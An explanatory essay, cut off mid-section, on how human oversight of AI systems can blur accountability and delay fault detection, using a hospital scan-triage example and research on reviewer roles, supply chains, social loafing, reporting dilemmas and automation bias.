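# How AI oversight mechanisms can obscure accountability and delay the detection of system failures

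## What is human oversight of an AI system, and what is it expected to do?

Human oversight of an AI system is any arrangement in which people monitor, check, approve, override or stop the system while it is in use. Hospitals, police forces, welfare agencies, employers and armies all have such arrangements. They exist because AI systems make mistakes, some of them serious, and a person who knows the work may catch a mistake before it hurts anyone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns people to watch how the system runs and what it produces, and to step in when professional judgement, a set criterion or the law calls for it. By this definition, oversight succeeds when it makes harm rarer or less severe, and having a person present is not enough to show that it has.

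Human oversight of an AI system can involve a developer, a deployer, operators and reviewers. For example, a hospital might buy an AI system to check the CT scans of patients with head injuries for bleeding inside the skull, which needs immediate attention. The system analyses each scan as it arrives, scores the probability of a bleed and moves high-scoring scans to the top of the radiologists' queue. The company that built the system is the developer, or "provider" in European Union law. The hospital is the deployer because it uses the system in its own work. An operator, such as an emergency doctor who acts on the system's alerts, runs or works with the system while it is in use. A reviewer checks its outputs, as a radiologist does when she opens a flagged scan and decides whether there is a bleed.

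One person can both operate an AI system and review it. For example, a radiologist works through a queue that the system has ordered and also judges whether the system ordered it correctly. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, see a risk in combining these roles, because someone whose work keeps a process running has less distance from it than an outside observer.

### In the loop and on the loop

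These arrangements are usually sorted by the person's place relative to a "loop", the path from the system's input to its effect on the world. With a human in the loop, an output takes effect only after a person has acted on it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and may step in. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

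In-the-loop and on-the-loop oversight differ in what happens when the person does nothing. A radiologist is in the loop for reports because no report goes out unless a radiologist signs it. Whoever supervises the queue is on the loop because the system goes on reordering it even if nobody looks. Baum and Laux find the same distinction in an older scale of automation levels. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion only if a person approves. At level six, it gives the person a limited time to object and then goes ahead, so silence counts as approval.

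An overseer's influence also depends on when they act. Only someone who can act before an output takes effect can change what happens to the current patient. Someone who reads the logs every Friday can change how the system treats later patients, and someone who decides beforehand which score moves a scan up the queue affects every case without reviewing individual scans.

In Baum and Laux's view, a person who clicks "approve" on each case without judging it is part of the process and provides no oversight. They also observe that European legal writing often treats a person's presence in the decision chain as oversight. The broad sense of the term is still more useful for describing what organisations actually install, which includes approval without judgment.

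### How much the person can change

A person can be essential to a process yet have almost no influence on it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise with a model from computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can and cannot compute. It models the software as a machine that may pause to consult an outside source, called an "oracle", and treats the person as that oracle. A real query is a point at which the person's answer affects which outputs remain possible. The power to halt the machine does not count as a real query.

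This gives three arrangements:

- In *trivial monitoring* there are no real queries. The person can let the machine finish or stop it, and the output depends on the input alone (mathematically, the machine computes a total function).
- In *endpoint action* there is exactly one real query, at the very end, and the person's answer is the output (a many-one reduction).
- In *involved interaction* there is more than one real query, possibly with no upper limit, and the machine computes further between them (a Turing reduction).

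Their example is a route planner in a car. Under trivial monitoring, the driver enters a start and a destination, gets one route, and takes it or ignores it. Under endpoint action, the planner offers several routes, perhaps the fastest, the most fuel-efficient and one with regular filling stations, and the driver picks one. Under involved interaction, the driver starts by saying they want to visit a sibling. The planner asks when, then what the driver needs to bring, then who else is coming, and each answer affects the next question. It may end by suggesting that the driver take the train, or travel on a day closer to the sibling's birthday.

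Counting clicks is a poor way to tell these arrangements apart. Answering twenty yes-or-no questions from a predetermined list is equivalent to choosing one of 2²⁰ ready-made options, a little over a million, so a long questionnaire can still be endpoint action (though people find it much easier to answer than a million-item menu). Software can also collect a person's answer and then discard it. Chiodo and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell from outside which arrangement a product has.

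Their scheme also doesn't match the distinction between the gate and the switch. For example, a radiologist might have to accept or reject a single AI-written report before it goes out, but be unable to edit it. She is in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition, because the report can't go out without her approval, but Chiodo and colleagues' definition makes her a trivial monitor. Chiodo and colleagues still call the power to stop a bad report a crucial safety role, but an organisation that describes her as "in the loop" has said very little about what she can do.

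### What the person is there for

Legislators who require a human in the loop rarely say what that human should accomplish. In *Humans in the Loop*, law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) distinguish nine purposes, some more admirable than others. The hospital examples in the table are invented.

| Purpose | What the person is there to do | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Put right wrong outputs, fit them to unusual circumstances, counter bias | A radiologist overrules a false alarm |
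| Resilience | Take over, or shut the system down, when it breaks | Staff go back to sorting scans by hand |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | A doctor explains why a scan had to wait |
| Dignitary | Show the affected person respect | A patient knows that a human being considered her case |
| Accountability | Carry legal or moral responsibility | The report bears a radiologist's signature |
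| Stand-in | Serve as proof that somebody has done something about the risk | The hospital's AI policy mentions medical review |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Treatment waits for a second look |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence | The radiology posts survive the purchase |
| Interface | Connect the system with the people who use it | A doctor turns a vague complaint into terms the software accepts |

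These purposes require different powers. Someone meant to correct errors must be able to change the result. Someone meant to justify decisions needs to understand how the system reached them, but doesn't need the power to change them. A "liability sponge", a phrase Crootof and colleagues take from earlier work on aviation, is there to take the blame and may need only to be present.

The same person can serve several purposes well and still fail at the one patients care about, which is correcting errors. A radiologist at the end of a night shift, with a long queue, may see the system's score but no explanation of it. Her signature slows the process a little, supports the hospital's policy and gives a court someone to identify as responsible. Whether she corrects any errors depends on having the time and concentration to read the images herself. The hospital can truthfully report that a doctor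 signs every scan, whether she catches every error or none. Crootof and colleagues add that people sometimes defend one purpose in terms of another. For example, professionals who want to protect their jobs tend to argue that they are needed to catch mistakes. Sometimes they are, which makes the argument hard for outsiders to judge.

### When oversight can work

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions as jointly necessary and sufficient for human oversight to reduce risk.

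The first is causal power, which means the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button on a factory robot gives causal power, but only the appearance of it if the button is broken. The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to see that a risk is present and which action would reduce it. The third is self-control, which means being able to choose that action and carry it through. Exhaustion can prevent this, as can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. The last is fitting intentions. A racist who supervises a university's admissions software may meet the other three conditions and still mark down the applicants he dislikes.

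The list rests on a conceptual argument that a person can reliably avert a risk only if some action would avert it and the person knows of that action, is able to take it and wants to. The argument sets no thresholds. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words like "sufficient" vague because overseeing a robot requires different things from overseeing an admissions tool. The experiments they summarise have mixed results. People sometimes catch a system's errors, sometimes overrule it when it is right, and sometimes show automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong.

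Overseers can lack one of these conditions, causal power, without anyone intending it. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between statistics students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors knew the subject, and each had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of their comments before letting them affect the students, and so used them to update the assistant only once. The tutors remained unsure whether their work made any difference, even after the researchers improved the interface. The study was small, covered one course and involved low stakes, but a better interface cannot give overseers causal power that their organisation withholds.

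### Responsibility, accountability and liability

People often use three words for being answerable for a failure as if they meant the same thing. Suppose the system gives a patient's scan a low score, the scan sits at the bottom of the queue for six hours, and the patient has a bleed.

Sterz and colleagues tie moral responsibility to their first three conditions, so that a person is responsible for an outcome if she had causal power, epistemic access and self-control with respect to it. A manager who knew that low-scoring scans wait for hours and could have changed the rule meets these conditions, but a radiologist who never saw the scan and had no way of knowing about it does not. More than one person can be responsible for the same outcome.

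Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, who has to explain and justify his or her conduct, and a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, with possible consequences for the actor. The forum might be a court, a parliament or a hospital's own safety board. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* divides the relationship into explanation, then questioning and judgement, then consequences. Accountability can fail at any of these steps. A developer may publish a long explanation that nobody has the standing to question, or a board may question people closely but have no power to impose consequences.

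Legal liability is narrower still, and concerns whom the law punishes or requires to pay. Sterz and colleagues warn against inferring it from moral responsibility, because legal definitions differ between countries and between areas of law. Liability and moral responsibility can differ greatly. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

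### Errors and faults

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, lists faults, errors and failures as separate threats to a computer system. The most important distinction for oversight is between an error, meaning one wrong output or action, and a fault, meaning the underlying defect that keeps producing errors until someone repairs it. A radiologist who spots a bleed that the system missed corrects the error and helps that patient, but does not repair the fault that caused it.

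Detecting a fault in the system differs from correcting individual errors because it can require counting corrections across a whole department. Suppose a change in scanner settings makes the system miss one bleed in five instead of one in ten. Twenty radiologists each see two bleeds a week and catch every miss. Over ten weeks, each makes four corrections instead of two, a change nobody would remark on. The department makes eighty instead of forty, which anyone counting the total would notice.

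Gaube and colleagues build this difference into their framework. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects the report on one patient. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases, such as a cluster of corrections or a shift in the rate of alerts, and the people who do it need the authority to restrict the system or have it retrained. They also need information from the radiologists. Without it, masking may occur, meaning that a fault stays hidden because people correct its errors, or work around them, without reporting them. The detection delay is the time from the start of a fault to its recognition by someone able to repair it.

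### Two separate charges

Critics of human oversight make two claims that are easily confused. They argue that oversight blurs accountability, because a reviewer between the system and its effects makes it harder to tell who must explain a failure. They also argue that oversight delays detection, because reviewers correct errors that would otherwise have exposed the fault.

Obscured accountability and delayed detection can occur separately. A hospital might log every correction and find the scanner problem within a fortnight, while the developer, the hospital and the radiologists each produce a contract that puts the duty to explain on somebody else. Another hospital might have a written policy that makes one safety officer answerable for the system, and everyone might know her name, but the fault could continue for a year if nobody tells her about the corrections.

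Chiodo and colleagues give a reason to think that reducing one of the two problems may worsen the other. When a person works closely with the system, the trail of questions and answers shows more of how the result came about, but it is harder to tell whose contribution decided it. When a person only approves the result at the end, that person is easy to identify, but the machine's working remains opaque. They call this trade-off unavoidable, though they base that conclusion on reasoning about the structure of the arrangements and offer no measurements from systems in use.

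The claims about accountability and detection are connected, because nobody can demand an explanation for a fault that nobody has found. Sterz and colleagues also suggest that a reviewer who must file a report after every override may stop overriding, so a rule meant to strengthen accountability would lead to fewer corrections. But the two claims need different evidence. Settling the accountability claim requires knowing who had to explain what, to whom, and with what consequences. Settling the detection claim requires knowing when the fault began, when someone able to repair it recognised it, and when that would have happened without the reviewers. No log records the last of these dates, so it has to be estimated by comparison.

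## How does responsibility get spread among developers, deployers and reviewers?

When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be hard to hold any one of them responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about government, where a policy may pass through dozens of offices before it harms anyone. Thompson thought individuals could still be held responsible, and wanted to ask what each official had done and could have known, rather than blame whoever sits at the top or the organisation as a whole. Answering that question requires an investigation by someone with the standing to carry it out.

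The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers in 1996, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) returns to her analysis. Companies write most software, and a company may have no single person who makes all the development decisions. Separate groups of engineers build different modules, which often rely on software from elsewhere. The most visible cause of a mishap may therefore be far removed from the decision that mattered. In the hospital from the last section, the most visible cause of a late diagnosis might be the radiologist who opened the scan after six hours, but the decision that mattered might be the choice, made months earlier in a meeting she didn't attend, of the score below which scans wait.

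### AI supply chains

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that the problem now extends across organisations. Many companies now rent a component as an online service, which the supplier keeps running and changing on its own computers, instead of buying a finished component and building it into their product. One of their examples is exam-monitoring software that repackaged Amazon's facial recognition service for universities. A student whom the software wrongly flagged would complain to the university, which would have to ask the software company, which would have to ask Amazon.

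Companies in such a chain know little about one another. Suppliers usually offer smaller customers a standard contract and make few checks on who they are or what they intend, so a supplier may not know that a customer is using its model to read brain scans. The customer may know little about companies even one or two steps away. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit on what each company knows the "accountability horizon". It matters because a court or regulator has to find the right organisation before it can demand an explanation, and that organisation has to know enough to give one.

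A review of Cobbe and colleagues' work, published in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, points out that most proposed rules assume that some party has the power to control the system's inputs, structure or outputs. Cobbe and colleagues argue that finding such a party has become much harder, not that none ever exists. They reason from how the industry works and don't count cases, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the evidence about which companies depend on which others as relatively underdeveloped. So nobody can yet say how often a failure gets lost between suppliers.

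*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a warning may never reach the organisation that uses a system. A supplier may withhold what it knows, most likely for commercial reasons. It may not realise that it has created a risk. Or the risk may arise only when several companies' products are used together. The third is the most difficult because no supplier has anything to disclose. The changed scanner settings in the previous section are an example. The scanner works as its manual describes, the software does well on images like those its developer tested, and the extra misses come only from using them together.

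The problem also arises with AI agents, which take actions as well as produce outputs. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes between systems in which one organisation governs every agent, shared platforms with agreed rules, and the open internet, which has no central authority. When agents from different organisations interact, failures can emerge that no single organisation's controls can reach. For example, a hospital could closely supervise its own scheduling agent but be unable to inspect an ambulance service's agent that keeps misreading its messages.

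### Four parties and one late scan

Suppose the developer of the hospital's scan-sorting system built it on an image-recognition model rented from another company. Such an arrangement is not unusual.

| Party | Knows how the system works | Sees its errors | Can change it | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | The underlying model, but not its use on brain scans | Almost none | The model | A standard contract with the developer |
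| Developer | The product, but only parts of the rented model | Those the hospital reports | The product | A sales contract with the hospital |
| Hospital managers | What the manual tells them | Complaints and incident reports | The score at which a scan moves up, and whether to keep the system | The purchase and the safety policy |
| Radiologist | The score on the screen | Those in her own cases | Her own report | Every report |

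The patient with the low score has a brain bleed and waits six hours. The supplier's engineers can say they sold a general model and never heard it would be used on brain scans. The developer's staff can say the product performed as tested until the hospital changed its scanner settings, and that the manual tells doctors not to rely on the score alone. The managers can say they bought a product with good test results and that their policy requires a radiologist to sign every scan. The radiologist can say she read the scan correctly within minutes of receiving it.

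All four statements are true, but none of them excuses anyone. Responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided, so the managers are not necessarily less responsible because the developer was careless too. But an investigator hears a true but incomplete account from each party, along with a reason to question someone else. The person who sees the errors most directly also has the least power to change the system, which harms both detection and accountability.

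*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests allocating responsibility by each party's knowledge, control, contribution to the risk and capacity to prevent harm. The principle seems right, but it doesn't settle the hospital's case because the criteria point to different parties. The developer knows most about the product, the managers control the threshold, and the radiologists have the only direct evidence that anything has changed, so someone still has to decide how much each criterion counts.

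By requiring the radiologist's signature, the hospital gave the developer and the managers someone besides each other to blame. Chiodo and colleagues warn of a "two-way deferral of responsibility", in which people rely too much on the machine's calculations while its designers rely too much on people to keep it safe. The developer might accept a weaker model because a doctor will look at every scan, and the doctor might look less carefully because the developer tested the model. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) describe a related imbalance, in which the work of judging moves from people to systems but accountability doesn't. The radiologist, who used to sign only for her own reading, now in effect also signs for the order in which the scans arrived. Kasneci and Kasneci offer this account as a perspective and don't estimate how common the imbalance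 is.

### Explaining a decision and attributing it

Better records look like the obvious remedy, but they run into the trade-off between explanation and attribution that Chiodo and colleagues call unavoidable.

Suppose the hospital's old software gave the radiologist one score per scan, and she made one decision about it. The hospital then buys a new version that works through each scan with her. It asks whether the patient takes blood thinners, then whether a faint shadow is only blur from movement, then whether last year's scan looked the same. If the final report misses a bleed, the log shows the whole exchange, which is far more informative than a score alone. But it is hard to say who missed the bleed. The radiologist called the shadow a blur after the software had suggested a blur and hadn't mentioned blood, and the software then gave the shadow less weight in everything that followed.

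The difficulty grows with each further question, even if the log is complete. An investigator could rerun the software with one answer changed, and sometimes that would work. But a different answer leads to different questions, and nobody knows how the radiologist would have answered them. If the supplier has since updated its model, the investigator may not be able to repeat even the original run.

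Calling the trade-off "unavoidable" still seems too strong if the aim is accountability, because the trade-off concerns how much each contribution affected the result. A law or contract can require a particular person to explain failures, however much or little they contributed, and a detailed log then helps them explain better.

Courts have also imposed liability when nobody could establish who caused the harm. Chiodo and colleagues point to British cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could show whose fibres had caused the disease, so the courts made employers liable in proportion to the exposure at their workplaces. Chiodo and colleagues see this as a possible inspiration for handling decisions shared between people and machines. The analogy is limited because asbestos exposure can be roughly measured in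 years and doses, while there is no agreed unit for a radiologist's contribution to a jointly written report.

### Two people checking the same output

Responsibility can also spread among reviewers. Adding a second reviewer is a natural way to catch errors the first might miss, and in theory it works well. If each reviewer catches 80% of errors and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, and catch 96%.

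The calculation assumes that neither reviewer changes her behaviour because of the other. If each becomes less careful and catches only 50% of errors, the pair catches 75%, which is worse than the 80% one careful reviewer catches alone. Each must catch more than about 55% for the pair to do better than that. Two careful reviewers also catch only 80% if they both miss the same errors, perhaps because the same software has drawn their attention to the same wrong part of the scan.

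Psychologists use the term "social loafing" for putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task alone. For example, people pull less hard on a rope when others are pulling too. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) tested for social loafing among people who supervise machines. Their 36 participants ran a simulated control room in a chemical plant. While ordering chemicals and changing coolant, they also monitored an automated system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. For each of its 144 diagnoses, they could click to see the two raw readings needed to verify it. Some participants worked alone, while others believed that a partner was monitoring the same system and that only the pair's joint result would count.

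People working alone fully checked 112 diagnoses on average, and people with a partner checked 85. Pairs covered 125 when a diagnosis counted as checked if either partner had checked it, which was not significantly more than one person alone. If each partner had checked as many as a solo worker and chosen independently what to check, the pair would have covered about 137. Over the 48 minutes, checking rose slightly among solo workers and fell slightly among partnered workers. The groups reported similar motivation in questionnaires. Because the automation never failed, the experiment measured how much people checked but not how many failures they would have missed.

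Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, found that participants who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation detected 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone. Even the pair's combined result was no better than a single person's. Another group also shared the task but expected feedback on their individual performance. They checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures, so their combined result was better than a single person's. The two groups differed in whether each person expected someone to look at her own results, which is close to being accountable for them.

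Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether the same thing happens when the partner is a machine. They had 42 students look for defects in 320 blurred images of circuit boards. Participants moved a small square with the mouse to sharpen one part of an image at a time, which let the researchers record where they looked and for how long. One group worked alone. The other received boards that an industrial robot arm called Panda had supposedly inspected and marked. In fact, the arm only moved as if it were inspecting them, and the researchers supplied the marks. Every defect was marked in the first 240 images, but five defects in the last 80 were not.

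Participants who worked with Panda found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for those who worked alone. Yet both groups searched about the same area of the boards, took about the same time and rated their own effort similarly. The researchers suspect that people with a robot partner kept moving the square over the boards but took in less of what it showed them. If so, a manager who monitors how long reviewers spend on each case would see nothing wrong.

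This result is suggestive at most, because it depends on only five defects and the two groups differed in more than having a partner. Only one group had seen 240 images of flawless marks, so trust in a reliable machine could explain the drop without any loafing. The practical effect for a hospital would be much the same either way, but the remedies might differ, because individual feedback addresses a lack of motivation and may do little for misplaced trust.

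### When double checking works

A study from the same laboratory supports double checking. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gave 60 participants a task that imitated the reading of mammograms. They searched 320 noisy images for the letter E among similar-looking Fs, and one image in ten contained an E. Some participants worked alone, and others were the first or second inspector in a pair, where neither saw the other's marks. The study found no sign of loafing in either position. Individuals working alone found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%, slightly more than the 65% expected from two independent solo workers. Pairs also raised more false alarms, 3.0 against 1.6 over the whole experiment.

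Cymek then repeated the test with 57 people and let the second inspector see marks that seemed to come from the first. A script actually made the marks, correctly marking every target for the first three quarters of the session and none after that. The second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors, and made far fewer false alarms. But they weren't significantly quicker than people working alone, who spent 7.6 seconds, and they found about as many of the unmarked targets, so by the usual definition they weren't loafing.

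Pairs in the repeat experiment still found about 67% of the targets in the final quarter, when the script had stopped. That figure probably overstates how well pairs would do in a real workplace, because the researchers combined the finds of real first inspectors with those of second inspectors who had never seen the first inspectors' actual marks. In a real workplace, the second inspector would see which images her colleague had marked and might assume the unmarked ones were safe.

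Results from outside the laboratory are more mixed. Screening programmes often have two radiologists read each mammogram, since only about three to five in a thousand show cancer and a miss can be fatal. Of the studies that Cymek reviews, some found that two readers detect slightly more cancers than one, another found no difference, and another found that extra false alarms outweighed the extra cancers. A further study found that readers who couldn't see a colleague's diagnosis detected marginally more cancers than readers who could, again with slightly more false alarms. None of these studies measured effort, so they can't show whether loafing explains the weaker results.

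The experiments suggest that double checking is effective when the checkers work separately, or at least when each expects to be judged on their own work. It seems to be less effective when they have competing tasks. In an earlier chemical-plant study by Cymek and a colleague, second checkers who had other jobs to do at the same time cut their effort substantially when they saw a reliable partner's ratings, though pairs still found more defects than individuals. A partner's mistakes can also help. In a study of document checking, people who followed a highly reliable colleague spent less time and missed more errors, but people who followed a less reliable one did not.

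To achieve the calculated 96%, a hospital would therefore have its second radiologist read the scan before seeing the software's score or her colleague's draft. This doubles the reading time, which the hospital bought the software to reduce.

### Adding more checkers

The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, took the worry further. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials wanted more guards at nuclear sites, and Sagan argued that more guards could make the sites less secure. He had three mechanisms in mind:

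- *Common-mode error.* One failure can defeat all the backups at once. An aircraft with more engines is less likely to lose all its thrust, but more likely to have an engine catch fire and destroy the whole aircraft. Likewise, each extra guard is another person who might be working for the attackers.
- *Social shirking.* Guards do less because they expect others to act, which is social loafing under another name.
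- *Overcompensation.* People feel safer because of the backup and take more risks.

Sagan illustrated shirking with a simple model, which Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, sets out and criticises. A lone guard is 75% effective. Each added guard takes 15 percentage points off the effectiveness of every guard, so two guards are 60% effective each, three are 45% effective each, and six are completely useless. Bunn changes one assumption. Each added guard now multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, a loss of 15% of what remains. If e is the effectiveness of each of N guards, the group's effectiveness is 1 − (1 − e)^N, which gives these figures:

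| Guards | Group effectiveness, subtracting 15 points | Group effectiveness, multiplying by 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Two guards are better than one in both versions. Beyond two, the result depends almost entirely on an assumption for which, Bunn complains, there was no public data. He finds the multiplying version more plausible, because many sites employ large numbers of guards and the people who run them evidently don't think a sixth guard would ruin security. He also notes that having more guards can strengthen their resolve. Guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a serious attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and more colleagues might persuade them to stay.

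*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulates all three of Sagan's mechanisms. In the simulation, common-mode error made security fall as the guard force grew. Shirking wasted effort and made the common-mode problem worse. Overcompensation alone didn't make the system backfire. Because the simulation is based on Sagan's hypotheses, it shows what would follow if they were true but can't show that they are true.

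For AI oversight, common-mode error seems a more serious worry than loafing, which has limits and which individual feedback seems to reduce. Ten conscientious reviewers may all miss the same bleed if they rely on the same faulty score to decide where to look.

### Who reports the fault?

Even if every reviewer notices that the system has begun to miss more bleeds, somebody still has to report it. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, the sociologist Andreas Diekmann (1985) analysed situations like this, in which one volunteer is enough and everyone would rather it were somebody else.

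Suppose there are N reviewers, none of whom can see whether the others have reported a fault. A single report gets the fault repaired, which benefits each reviewer by 1. Reporting takes time and paperwork and may irritate a manager, which reduces the benefit to the reviewer who reports by a, a fraction between 0 and 1. A lone reviewer always reports, because 1 − a is greater than 0.

With two or more reviewers, there is an equilibrium in which each stays silent with the same probability, q. A reviewer will choose at random only if reporting and silence have the same expected payoff. Reporting always yields 1 − a, while silence yields 1 unless the other N − 1 reviewers are all silent too, for an average of 1 − q^(N−1). The two are equal when q^(N−1) = a, so q = a^(1/(N−1)). The probability that all N stay silent is q^N, or a^(N/(N−1)).

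If reporting costs a fifth of what the repair is worth to each reviewer (a = 0.2), the results are:

| Reviewers | Chance that a given reviewer reports | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

As the group grows, each person becomes less likely to report and, more surprisingly, so does the group as a whole. The chance that nobody reports rises towards a, which is 20% here.

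The model leaves out the main benefit of a larger group, which is that someone is more likely to notice the fault. It also treats everyone as equally affected and equally calculating, but real departments usually contain at least one person who reports everything. Finally, the model covers a single decision. If ten reviewers faced that decision afresh every week, a 17% chance that nobody reports the fault would delay the report by only about a day and a half on average.

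What psychologists call "pluralistic ignorance" may also be needed to explain longer delays. Ghaffarzadegan describes it as bystanders assuming that nothing is wrong because nobody else looks concerned. For example, a radiologist who hears no complaints in the first week may decide that the extra misses were bad luck, and her silence then reassures her colleagues.

The model has a simple solution in its other equilibria, where one particular reviewer always reports and the rest never do. She reports because she knows that nobody else will, and the others can safely leave it to her. The group then does as well as a lone reviewer, provided that everyone knows who she is. Making reporting easier also helps. With ten reviewers, reducing the burden of reporting from a fifth of the benefit to a fiftieth lowers the chance that nobody reports from 17% to about 1%.

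## Why do reviewers approve outputs that are wrong?

Reviewers can only report errors that they notice. Sharing the job can reduce each reviewer's effort, but even people who review alone often approve wrong outputs without suspecting anything. Several causes contribute, and they usually occur together at work, so it is hard to tell how much each one matters.

### Following the system

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, as when a radiologist reports a bleed that isn't there because the system gave the scan a high score. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, as when a radiologist misses a bleed because the system gave the scan a low score.

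*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the medical evidence for both. The clearest estimate for errors of commission comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

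The drop would probably be smaller in a hospital. No patient's treatment depended on the ratings, and systems in clinical use are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. The comparison also combines the harm from bad advice with the benefit of good advice.

Errors of omission may be harder to guard against, because reviewers see nothing on the screen to disagree with. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Without prompts, they found a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed, but with prompts they found only 39%. This study was small too, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

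Wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers told them it came from an AI system or a human expert. So automation bias may be largely an ordinary habit of taking advice when unsure. Training doesn't reliably remove it. In a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received suggestions with planted errors still reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

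The effort needed to correct an output also affects whether reviewers approve it. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions, and they corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. This supports Sterz and colleagues' worry about making reviewers file a report after every override.

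### When following the system hides the evidence

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors discover that an AI system is wrong when they can see how their patients fare. In the experiment, 105 doctors each decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors saw each patient's result immediately after making their decision.

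The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients whom the AI had labeled "highly sensitive" and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, the difference between the two recovery rates. The doctors' average rating was 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients, which was too high, and 51 for the others, which was almost exactly right.

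In a second experiment, with 118 doctors, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug. The doctors gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 0.

One reason may be that following the labels left the doctors without the evidence they needed to test the labels. A doctor who treats 78% of 30 patients leaves only six or seven untreated, so she sees many treated patients recover but has few untreated ones to compare them with. In a hospital, a doctor who always treats the patients that a system recommends treating would never find out how those patients would have done without treatment.

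Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors may have acted sensibly. They knew nothing about the disease, had no medical histories, and may have assumed, as doctors usually can, that somebody had validated the system. These circumstances would excuse their treatment decisions better than their ratings, which were supposed to reflect what they had seen.

### Long reliable service

Automation bias affects what people do with a system's output. It differs from automation complacency, which AHRQ, the US government's healthcare research agency, defines as the tendency to monitor automated systems poorly. Good performance encourages complacency. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a comparison of American military cadets with the general public, quotes a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its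 accuracy varied. Improving a system may therefore make its reviewers worse at catching the errors that remain.

It is reasonable to check a system less as it proves reliable, since reviewers have limited attention and other work needs it. But a good record only describes how the system performed in the past. If the hospital changes its scanner settings, the radiologists still have two years of good experience with the system, but they can no longer use it to judge how often the system misses a bleed.

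### Rare errors

Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 head scans over five weeks, and ten of them show a bleed. An AI system gives high scores to nine of those ten and wrongly gives high scores to 50 clear scans. That leaves 941 low-scoring scans, one of which shows a bleed. Then the scanner settings change, and the system begins to miss two bleeds in ten instead of one.

| Over five weeks | Before the change | After the change |
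|---|---|---|
| Bleeds with a high score | 9 | 8 |
| Clear scans with a high score | 50 | 50 |
| Low-scoring scans | 941 | 942 |
| Bleeds among the low-scoring scans | 1 | 2 |
| Chance that a low-scoring scan is clear | 99.89% | 99.79% |

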